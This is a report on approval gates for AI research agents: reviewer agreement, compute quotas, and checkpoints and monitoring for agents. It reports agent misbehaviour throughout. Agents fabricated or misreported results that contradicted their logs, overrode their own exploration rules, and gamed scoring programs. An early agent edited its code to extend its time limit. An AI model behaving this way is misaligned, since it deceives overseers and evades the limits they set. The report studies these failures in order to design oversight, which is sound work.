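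The recorded discussions explain much of the disagreement. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Clearer documents and more time would probably prevent many of these disagreements. In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. A pilot can replace some of these guesses with data. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A pilot can't settle that, so an organisation has to tell its reviewers what it values.

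A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had only about ten minutes per proposal. This matches the timetable, which gave them 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. A reviewer with a whole day and the results of a pilot should do better. The experiment also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried them out.

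### How far grant reviewers agree

Grant reviewers usually have more time and more at stake, but they don't agree much either. Researchers measure agreement with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if reviewers always give the same score and about 0 if their scores are unrelated. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

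There is only weak evidence that reviewers with more expertise would agree more often. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement varied with the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, and the depth of the review. Several of these factors were associated with disagreement, but most of the effects were small. The funders had not assigned reviewers at random, so even the small effects may have other causes. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement mainly to reviewers weighing originality, feasibility and track record differently, even under shared guidelines, and not to incompetence. Different weights also accounted for 21% of the disagreements in TASTE.

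Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding line to scores from pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best, and expertise made no difference. Part of the gap would appear by chance, because reviewers who give few top marks will seldom both give one to the same application. Still, reviewers at an approval gate are more useful for picking out clearly bad projects than for finding the best ones.

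Very few studies of grant review can compare scores with what the research later achieved. One analysis of about 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a reanalysis in which almost all of that predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the best-scoring fifth, scores distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones with an accuracy of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Even the success of the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. Projects that have passed a pilot are similar to the best-scoring fifth in that many of the weak ones have already been removed.

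### What this level of agreement is worth at a gate

Researchers can convert agreement between reviewers into an error rate by treating each score as true quality plus random error. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) does this for several grant programmes to illustrate the method. With two reviewers per application, a reliability of 0.14 and funding for only the top 5%, about three-quarters of the winners would not belong in that 5%. With more than four reviewers, a reliability of 0.37 and funding for the top 51%, 18% of the winners would not belong in the funded group. These are minimum error rates, because reviewers who share a prejudice can agree and all be wrong.

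The same approach gives a rough answer for the worked example, in which 37% of the projects that pass their pilot are bad. Suppose that quality and scoring errors both follow a bell curve, that reviewers reject the lowest-scoring fifth of projects, and that costs and losses are the same as in the earlier calculations.

| Reviewers | Bad projects refused | Good projects refused | Average net gain per project |
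|---|---|---|---|
| One, reliability 0.18 | 33% | 12% | −$2,700 |
| One, reliability 0.37 | 39% | 9% | $2,100 |
| Two, 0.37 each, scores averaged | 44% | 6% | $3,800 |
| Four, 0.37 each, scores averaged | 49% | 3% | $3,000 |

A single reviewer is therefore worth having at one end of the National Science Foundation's range but not at the other. Adding a second reviewer helps here because averaging two scores cancels some of the reviewers' errors. Requiring a second signature reduced the gain in the earlier calculation because each person held a veto, so their wrong refusals added up. By the fourth reviewer, the fees exceed the value of the extra accuracy. All these figures are optimistic because they assume that whatever reviewers agree on is true quality.

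### AI models as reviewers

An AI model could provide the second opinion for almost nothing, but most models did little better than chance on the 92 pairs in TASTE. The best, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time and the worst 41%, with a margin of error of about ten points each way. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

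Some of the models' errors have simple causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability a model gave by up to 25 percentage points, so an organisation that consults a model should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discard the answer if it changes. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected.

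A model's strictness can matter as much as its judgement. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts who had read the same text. With an ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the weak proposals and passed all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but rejected 25.6% of the sound ones. If those rates held in the worked project, the ordinary prompt would save about $1,500 per project and the aggressive one would lose about $4,800, before any fee. If each bad project also carried $100,000 of expected harm to outsiders, the aggressive prompt would gain about $15,600 and the ordinary one about $3,500.

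The labels in TASTE are human preferences, so a model can disagree with them without being wrong about the research. But a model whose answer depends on the order of the proposals is a poor basis for approving a much larger run, so people should keep making that decision for now.

People who consult a model risk automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. TASTE does not measure this, because its judges read AI-written proposals but saw no AI verdict on them. One plausible safeguard is TASTE's procedure of having reviewers record their own scores before they hear anyone else's. A reviewer who has already given a proposal a low score will at least notice if the model recommends approving it.

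### Agents given the question of an unpublished paper

Reviewers at a gate see work that has already begun, and an experiment with research agents came closer to that situation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model and a separate allowance of graphics processors. The papers' authors then graded the results as if they were conference submissions, a method the team calls shadow evaluation.

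Ordinary conference review would have been a poor standard of comparison. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and each time the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The two figures are consistent if the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions. If each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and only half of them are the same, they disagree on 25.

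The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but failed mainly in judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. One grader said it was "a huge leap" to claim that no signal could work because a few had failed.

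People who know the field did not fully foresee where the agents would fail. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve collaborators. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and ten of the twelve correctly expected shortcuts. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and seven of eleven expected them to cherry-pick results, but neither happened. A reviewer with the same expectations would have checked for broken code and selective reporting, whereas the faults were in the choice of data and the reasoning.

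Two of the runs show where a gate could have saved money. In the personas project, the agent scaled up a negative finding to models of up to 14 billion parameters. It later compared the method with a rival given the same training budget, which overturned the paper's main claim. A launch review that required this comparison first might have prevented the larger runs. In a repeat of the tables project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out ideas before it began to scale one up, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Separate budgets for the pilot and the full-scale phase would have kept money in reserve.

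The results come from five runs on two questions, including two early trials. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. Several stronger models have appeared since. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show how often such graders would reject good work. It does suggest that people who know a question well can recognise poor work on it, but each review took experts days. At the rates in the worked project, that could cost several times the $2,000 fee.

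A later test of newer models found a problem that would be harder for a reviewer to spot. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems set by specialists from US national laboratories, Inc. Russia reported. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, most often because they described work that the system had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of the 21 papers that passed the honesty check, but it was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception in their runs, perhaps partly because they had told the main agent to check the work of its subagents, the helpers it delegates tasks to. In five cases it caught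 a subagent inventing or misreporting results. Since the two tests had different results, a reviewer should check an agent's report against its logs.

### Checkpoints that an agent can pass by itself

Kirgis and colleagues also built a gate into their experiment. They barred the agents from starting to write for the first 48 hours, because agents in early trials had settled on an approach too soon. A subagent could lift the bar if it judged the exploration sufficient. The agents still committed early. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The tables agent kept exploring into the second day, but it had committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned. The agents could meet the minimum time without considering any alternatives, and the subagent checking the quality of their exploration was the same kind of system as they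 were.

The agents also received plenty of criticism of their drafts from a reviewing subagent and outside AI reviewing tools. Over fifteen rounds, the subagent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over. One outside tool was more lenient than the rest, and both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight in their final reports. None of these reviewers could stop the project or withhold its budget. At a gate, by contrast, a team that receives a "recycle" decision doesn't get the larger budget until it has dealt with the criticism.

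People also persist with failing projects, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had business students decide how to divide a company's research money. After bad results, students who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it more of the next round of funding than students who had inherited the choice. The money was imaginary, so the size of the effect may differ in a real laboratory, but the result favours having someone who did not approve the pilot sign off on the full-scale phase, either alone or with the person who did.

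Thresholds set in advance are meant to guard against the same tendency, but they work only if someone enforces them. The agents in the shadow evaluations acknowledged their rules on exploration time at first and later ignored them. The wound trial's committees approved a main phase despite a red rating, and had reasonable grounds. A threshold is more useful if it changes who decides. For example, an ordinary reviewer could decide on a project that meets its criteria, and someone with no earlier involvement in the project could decide if it misses them.

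A direct test of human checkpoints would assign the same questions to agents with and without a reviewer between stages, give both groups the same amount of computing, and have experts grade the results blind. Some systems already make such a test possible. Kirgis and colleagues note that Agent Laboratory, which links literature review, experiments and writing, lets people give feedback between stages. But feedback and approval need separate tests, because a person who suggests a better dataset can improve a paper through advice alone, without deciding whether it deserves more computing.

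### Whether weak reviewers make a gate a formality

If two experts agree only slightly more often than chance, a sceptic can argue that a sign-off merely makes a random choice look like a considered decision. The evidence supports this argument when a single reviewer skims proposals and picks the most promising projects. The support is weaker when a gate refuses only the weakest projects, because reviewers agree more about those.

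Defenders of gates reply that a review can be useful even if the reviewer has poor judgement, because the team has to prepare evidence for it. The pilots in the British clinical trials led to some useful design changes, even though the gate rarely stopped a trial. The disagreements in TASTE also offer some support, because almost a quarter came from misread or confusing text, and a team that must explain its plan to a stranger has a reason to write clearly. The shadow evaluations are evidence against relying on preparation alone, because the agents prepared draft after draft for review and kept the same flawed approach.

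Defenders also argue that a named signatory will take more care. The judges in TASTE would not have had to explain a failed project, so they may have been less careful than a manager whose name is on the approval. But responsibility can also make people too cautious, because others can see when an approved project fails but rarely learn that a refused one would have worked. In the worked project, refusing a good project is a bigger loss than approving a bad one, so a signatory who fears blame could do more damage than a careless one. An organisation can reduce this risk by recording refusals as well as approvals, and by occasionally running a refused project on a small budget to check the reviewer's decision.

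Even if a reviewer never refused anything, a $2,000 review would break even as long as preparing for it led teams to abandon or fix one bad $75,000 project in about every 38 reviews. An organisation that doubts its reviewers' judgement could therefore keep requiring evidence and have someone check only that the evidence is complete and matches the logs. That check depends much less on taste, and people with less experience could do it.

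## Research agents in use: how approved compute limits hold up

A reviewer's compute limit constrains a research agent only if software rejects the agent's jobs once they exceed it. A job scheduler can do this if someone has translated the reviewer's approval into numbers it can check. People can't enforce the limit by watching, because agents work at night and submit jobs in batches.

### From a sign-off to a refused job

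In the document-training project from the first section, the signatory approved 200,000 GPU-hours, half a million dollars and ninety days. To enforce the compute and time limits, the cluster's administrators open an account on the scheduler with a balance of 200,000 GPU-hours and a closing date ninety days away. A program that reads the signed record could do the same. Every job must be submitted under an account, and the scheduler won't start a job if its account is empty or closed.

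Each job request includes the number of chips and a maximum running time. If an agent requests 64 chips for up to ten hours, the scheduler sets aside 640 GPU-hours before the job starts and later returns whatever the job didn't use. If the scheduler checked only for a positive balance, it could start a hundred of these jobs at once on an account with 500 GPU-hours left, and the project could exceed its limit by up to 63,500 GPU-hours. The scheduler can also compare a job's latest finishing time with the closing date, so that a six-day run can't start with fewer than six days left.

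The balance limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to run jobs. Many agents use their researcher's own login, which may also give access to other projects' accounts and a cloud subscription. A separate credential that can submit jobs to only one account and expires when the approval ends is safer. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a research portal that does part of this. The portal issues a scheduler token in the user's name at the start of each session, and agents in that session use it to submit jobs. The facility can trace every job to a person, and the agent can do nothing that the person couldn't. But the token is tied to the user rather than to one approved project, so it doesn't confine the agent to that project.

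Only a new sign-off should raise the compute balance, so neither the agent nor its researcher should be able to edit the account, and the program holding the limits should run where the agent can't access it. The AI Scientist, an early research agent, tried to extend its own time limit by editing its code, its developers reported in 2024. Supercomputing centres already prevent users from changing their own balances, and OpenAI's Control Room checks authorisation outside the job's own code.

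### Alerts, quotas and leaks

A cloud budget usually just sends an email when spending passes a set amount, and the machines keep running. Suppose an agent starts 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each and the alert goes out at 8 p.m. If no one reads it until 8 a.m., the project will have spent another $30,000. Billing data can also arrive hours late, and each hour of delay adds $2,500.

A quota automatically blocks jobs that exceed it, even when no one is monitoring the system. But cloud quotas usually cap the number of chips in use at one time, not a project's total use. A quota of 100 chips allows 2,400 GPU-hours a day, so a project could use 200,000 GPU-hours in about 83 days and keep running. A team using the cloud therefore also needs a program that tracks total use and withdraws the agent's credential when it reaches the approved figure. A hard limit can stop a run an hour before it finishes.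 Setting hours aside in advance avoids most such losses, and a training program that regularly saves its state can resume after a new approval.

Even a strictly enforced quota fails if it measures the wrong thing. A quota on an account shared by five projects, for example, lets any of them use up the hours a reviewer approved for the other four. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, prevent this in their automated research system by labelling each computing task with the step of the plan it serves. Agents can reach only their own resources, and the platform reclaims the chips when a task ends or is interrupted.

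A limit on the size of each job also fails to cap the total, because an agent can submit many small jobs. FARS produced 166 papers at an average cost of about $1,120. In the worked example, a $2,000 human review was worth its cost only for main phases above $25,000, so none of these projects would have qualified for review. Together they cost about $186,000, well over twice the $75,000 main phase in that example. Small projects can go without individual review, but someone should still approve their total budget.

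A compute limit can leave out the agent's own use of a language model, which is often billed separately from the cluster. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that trained small language models as one of its tasks. The agent's own model use cost $9.47, and the graphics processor cost about $25 or more. Neither a cap on model spending nor a cap on GPU-hours would have covered the whole expense by itself. Kirgis and colleagues capped the two separately in their shadow evaluations.

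### The self-driving laboratory in Toronto

One of the fullest records of approved limits in use comes from chemistry. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent operate an instrument in a self-driving laboratory at the University of Toronto. In such laboratories, software chooses experiments and machines carry out at least part of them. The instrument separates a liquid sample into its components and helps to identify them by mass. Chemists had prepared 28 wells on a plate, with six oxidant systems at four strengths and four controls. The agent had to find the reaction that produced the most of a particular dye. Its scarce resource was injections, each a measurement of one sample, just as GPU-hours are the scarce resource on a cluster.

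The agent drafted limits from the researcher's instructions. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the wells it could sample and a maximum of 20 injections. The researcher approved them once, on a yes-or-no card, and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then needed no more approvals within those limits.

Each request then had to pass software checks in three places. The program hosting the agent compared the request with the approved limits. The laboratory's database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the project. The instrument's computer checked that the method was on an approved list and that the instrument was available. In 465 tool calls, these checks refused or deferred 12 requests.

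| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The experiment already had a set of approved limits | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet switched on permission to act | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Most of the 465 tool calls did not involve the instrument, because the agent also read files and analysed data. Ten of the refusals came when the agent tried to submit wells, and 31 submissions went through, so the checks stopped about a quarter of its attempts. The agent usually responded sensibly to refusals, for example by posting its request for the researcher to review when it lacked permission to act.

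The six repeated or duplicate requests are the best evidence that the checks were useful. Without the checks, the agent could have resubmitted requests in a loop or run the same measurement twice. The same faults on a cluster would waste GPU-hours. But the agent never tried to exceed the injection limit or use an unapproved method, so the campaign didn't test whether the software would have blocked either.

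The agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, and in that longest stretch it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes of the campaign, so the checks had little or nothing to stop during the long stretch. The stakes were also low, because the instrument takes one sample at a time and the limit was a few dozen injections. By comparison, an agent with 1,000 GPUs could use 8,450 GPU-hours in that time.

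The limit failed when the researcher raised it without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval process. The campaign's purpose also changed, from finding the best reaction within a budget to measuring all of them. The researcher had the authority to approve a higher limit, and Liu and colleagues disclose the change as a weakness of their design. A similar edit to the document-training project's limit would release another 100,000 GPU-hours.

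A laboratory can fix this by making a proper amendment as quick as editing the record directly, and then allowing only the approval software to change the record. The quick amendment matters as much as the restriction, because a researcher without a fast, legitimate way to change a limit will look for another way or ask for far too high a limit at the start.

The campaign used 20 injections, which was the original limit the researcher had approved. This count excludes 11 single measurements made before the approval and one blank run during method development. Including those, the laboratory made 32 injections, 60% over that limit. A computing project's count will also fall short of its total use if early runs draw on a general account and the count against the approved limit starts from zero.

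Liu and colleagues did not test the emergency stop or the control that cancels the agent's current turn. Neither control would interrupt a measurement already under way. OpenAI's experience in September, when a run failed to halt automatically, is a good reason to test a stop before relying on it. The laboratory's checks also did not cover chemical hazards, so a dangerous experiment could have passed them if it used an approved method and a registered well.

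A later simulation suggests that the size of a limit can affect how an agent works. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored measurements to an agent, with limits between 1 and 28 injections. With eight or more, it found the best reaction every time, typically at about the seventh injection. With all 28 available, it worked through the plate in order and did not reach the best reaction until the 21st. Only one run used the largest limit, so the difference could be chance. If the pattern holds, a high limit can slow the search even when expense is not a concern, so the approver should say whether the aim is a quick answer or full coverage.

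### Four other ways to divide the decision

Other research systems require human approval at different points, and some don't require it at all. PegasusAI Studio, the portal with user tokens, asks for a person's approval before submitting any workflow (a set of linked computing jobs). Users can turn off confirmation for routine commands but not for workflow submissions. Agents may edit files freely in the user's project folders, but they must ask before writing elsewhere, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings.

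One approval in Studio can start hundreds of jobs. A gravitational-wave analysis ran 350 in 54 minutes from a single launch. In another project, an agent reconstructing black-hole images from telescope data had two failed runs. It repaired the software with the user's approval, resubmitted the workflow and completed all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. Asking before each submission lets the user see every retry, but a user who reviews one workflow at a time can still miss growth in total compute use. Thareja and colleagues want evidence that an agent can handle a kind of action reliably before they let it act unattended. They have built a way to record whether its repairs work, but had no user feedback to analyse when they wrote.

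*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a study at University College Dublin in which an agent had ten weeks to design an image-recognition network. The agent handled individual experiments, submitting about 150 jobs and using about 2,400 GPU-hours. The researchers handled the larger steps and listed nine interventions, including the decisions to move to harder data and larger models. These decisions resemble the approval gates described in this report, but the researchers made them while running the study, with no separate reviewer.

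The Dublin agent could run only one job at a time. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this rule to keep the effect of each change clear, but it also limited growth in compute use. The agent's 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks average out to about 1.4 chips in constant use. An agent under this rule couldn't launch the hundred simultaneous runs imagined in the first section, but it could still submit one very large job. The longest run lasted about six days, so the rule also needs a limit on job size.

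The study also shows why someone should review progress before an agent reaches its approved compute limit. A single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gain on the first benchmark, and the agent later tested dozens of ideas with little improvement. Progress resumed after the researchers made several changes, including giving the agent access to scientific literature. They ended the programme when results levelled off again. This was one agent on one problem, but a compute limit alone would have let it continue until the hours ran out.

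FARS replaces the reviewer with an automatic check. After a project's main experiments, the system tests whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. If it does, the project goes on to further analysis. If not, the system can write up the negative result without putting more resources into the failed idea. An earlier check screens proposals, but after repeated failures it lets the best available draft through, so one always advances, as in successive halving.

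In its first public deployment, FARS ran for 417 hours on a cluster of 160 graphics processors. Volunteer experts then reviewed 140 of its 166 papers. Only 16 had average scores that reached the acceptance threshold, and 14 of those had just one reviewer. The review standard allowed for short papers and negative results, so failed hypotheses alone don't explain the low scores. Reviewers also flagged integrity problems in 39 papers. At $1,120 each, the reviewed papers cost about $157,000, or nearly $10,000 for every paper that reached the threshold. The automatic checks kept a large operation running but were much worse at selecting research that experts valued.

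Infinity Machine goes further and records an approval with no person involved. In its autonomous mode, an agent chooses an open problem and writes the program that will score the answers. A part of the system that agents cannot edit tests the program on cases with known results, and a second agent then tries to fool the program. If the program passes, the system installs the task and records the approval as automatic, along with the grounds for it. In the other modes, a person must approve any scoring program an agent proposes.

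Labelling the approval as automatic is good practice because it prevents an auditor from later mistaking it for a person's signature. The checks had mixed results in the three autonomous runs that Ganesan reports. One audit rejected a task because the record it aimed to beat was out of date. In another run, the scoring program scored results in the wrong direction and no check caught the error. Each run cost less than $10, so hiring a reviewer would have made no sense. A person had also set the spending cap, $4 by default for each agent run, and the system checked it before every call to the model. In a run using 200,000 GPU-hours, the same scoring error could waste the whole budget even though the log showed a valid approval.

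### When an automatic check does better than a person

The strongest argument for automatic checks comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a research gate requires. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. A high approval rate is not itself a fault, since most requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

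To measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what behaviour the study would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed level.

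The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The experiment also covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless ones. Even so, the gap is large enough to make per-action approval a poor main defence. One command that the automatic check stopped inside Anthropic would have deleted training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

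The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people engage more when asked what to do next, which supports asking for approval between phases instead of at every step. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, because they may reject a plan only to ask for a better one.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when needed. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share is over 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for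 newcomers. This can work well when a person is following one agent, but nobody is there to interrupt an overnight run.

Automatic checks are therefore better for frequent decisions with a clear rule, such as whether a job fits the remaining balance. They work less well when the rule itself may be wrong. Ganesan reports that agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of attempts. Anthropic's check also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. After an outside firm helped strengthen the check, it still missed 7% of a set of deliberately designed attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

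Infinity Machine describes a sensible way to combine automatic checks with human review. When the system proposes a change to its own instructions or tools, an automatic gate compares performance and cost before and after. If the measured improvement is suspiciously large, the gate holds the change for a person to examine. A research cluster could do the same with pilots, sending ordinary results to the usual reviewer and surprisingly good ones for closer review, since bugs and gamed scores are common causes of sudden improvements.

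### Spending that outgrows its limit

Setting the right compute limit is hard when agent use grows as fast as it has at OpenAI. The company reports what its researchers' agents would cost per day at list prices for the median researcher and for the 90th percentile, the level that only the heaviest tenth of users exceed. The August figures in the table come from OpenAI (2026), and those for the other two months come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

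| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

A limit of $1,200 a day, set in August at twice the median, would have stopped the typical researcher by September. The company would have had to consider requests for more from at least half its researchers or raise everyone's limit. Approvers who often grant routine increases would get used to saying yes, much as they do with frequent permission requests. Limits tied to a project avoid some of this because they depend on what the study needs, not on how much people used agents last month.

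These sums are also large compared with a project's computing budget. A ninety-day approval covers about 64 working days. At October's rate, the median researcher's agents would use about $154,000 of model time in that period, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile would use nearly $1.5 million. The document-training project's half-million-dollar budget covers only GPU-hours, so a single heavy user could spend nearly three times that amount on agents without any of it counting against the budget. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower than list prices, but an outside laboratory paying list prices would owe the full amount.

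Researchers value coding agents enough to resist tight limits. OpenAI reports that, in a survey, its median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once and over a tenth at least 16, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When a researcher runs 16 agents, a limit on each one is almost useless without a second limit on their combined compute.

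Uber introduced spending limits for individual users only after it had strongly encouraged staff to use AI tools and exhausted its annual AI budget in four months, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. At that average rate, a full year would have cost three times the budget. The spending came from many employees' combined use rather than one agent out of control, so the relevant protection would have been a limit on the shared total.

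Agents can also waste compute while staying within every limit. An engineer writing for O'Reilly left an agent running experiments overnight on a rented GPU. Each time the agent saved the file containing a training setting, another program on the machine changed that setting. The agent checked the version it had saved, not the one that ran, and continued for about four hours with a setting it had not chosen. The jobs finished normally and produced plausible numbers, so no alert went off. The engineer noticed only because the results had stopped improving.

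A spending limit would have capped that loss but not detected it. Checking before each run whether the file had changed would have caught this fault, and a rule to pause after a set number of experiments without improvement would have caught similar ones. PegasusAI Studio has a similar warning for jobs that run at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. Its developers added the warning after a step that normally takes seconds occupied a machine for forty minutes while the run appeared healthy.

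Teams sometimes run out of time to check results before they run out of compute. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a field to work in and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expected to need months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but the unchecked results are poor evidence for a larger run. An approval can therefore release each block of GPU-hours only after the team has reviewed the results of the last one.

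## What a launch review should contain

Software can enforce only the limits that someone has set, so in a launch review a team proposes limits for the full study and a reviewer decides whether the study justifies them. Most reviews can fit on one page if each answer points to a record the reviewer can open, such as a results file or a job log. The page needs eight items: the question, the pilot's results, an outside check, a compute estimate, the hazards of scaling up, monitoring and a way to stop, what the agent may change, and the conditions for ending early.

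### What each item is for

A team should state its question in a sentence and explain why a small study can't answer it. It should also name a decision that the result would change and a cheaper approach it has already tried. Many training projects fail because nobody needed the model, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training language models. Typically, a group gets access to chips for a few months and only then looks for something to train. Hugging Face suggests first spending a few days trying to reach the goal with an existing model.

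A launch review should show the pilot's results beside the progression criteria, give the date the team wrote those criteria, and list every attempt, including the failures. In Hugging Face's experience, researchers can confidently rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but they need to test a change that helps a small model for longer before relying on it. Ruling out a change this way assumes the pilot was well tuned, since Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning can make a good method look bad.

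Someone outside the team should check the code, data and metrics, because people overlook their own mistakes. The Kempner Institute warns that an agent can also write code that scores well without doing what its report describes. The checker recalculates the score from the saved model, searches the training data for test questions and reads the code behind the main result. A note listing the files and commands used lets someone else repeat the check. The evidence should also include tests that the research agent did not control. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that agents gamed the scoring in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks without being told to.

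Some faults appear only at full scale. When Hugging Face began training its SmolLM3 model on 384 chips, the speed collapsed within hours because the full 24-terabyte dataset overloaded the shared storage, which the smaller pilot datasets had not done. The speed kept dropping after the engineers moved the data, because the data-loading program slowed down as the planned number of training steps rose. They could reproduce this fault on a single machine. A short rehearsal with the full dataset and the real number of steps would probably have exposed it, and perhaps the storage problem too.

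Scaling up can also affect people and systems outside the project. The team should list everything the full study adds to the pilot, such as tools, network access, a more capable model or longer unattended work. Some of these additions may require a safety case. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, Google's account of how it reviewed new services, describes how automated programs can overload a failing service by retrying constantly, whereas people can send requests only as fast as they can click. Google's remedy is to make each program wait longer after every failure, and a laboratory can require the same of an agent that resubmits failed jobs.

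The reviewer also needs to know who will notice trouble and how they will stop the run. According to the engineering guide *Fault Tolerance*, colleagues on many clusters who find a problem while a run's owner is asleep can't easily stop it, because they lack administrator rights. *GPUAlert* (2026) gives the example of a crashed job that nobody hears about for four hours. On 64 reserved chips, that would waste 256 GPU-hours, almost as much as the 300-GPU-hour pilot in the worked project.

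A launch review needs more evidence than a list of safety features, because some of them may be switched off. KempnerForge, the Kempner Institute's training software, saves a run's state when the scheduler tells it to stop, but users have to turn on its check for stalled connections between chips and run its chip health check by hand. The team should therefore test the stop during the pilot by having a colleague who doesn't own the job stop it, record how long that took, and restart it from the saved copy. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, includes "monitoring the monitoring", which is worth copying because a lack of alerts can mean either that the run is healthy or that the alarm is broken.

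The page should also list what the agent may do by itself. It may restart a failed job from a saved copy, because that doesn't affect what the study means. A person should decide whether to change the test questions, the scoring code, the data sources or the number of runs, because those changes do affect it. The reviewer should compare the list with the agent's actual permissions. For example, if the agent may not change the test questions, it should not have write access to the file that holds them.

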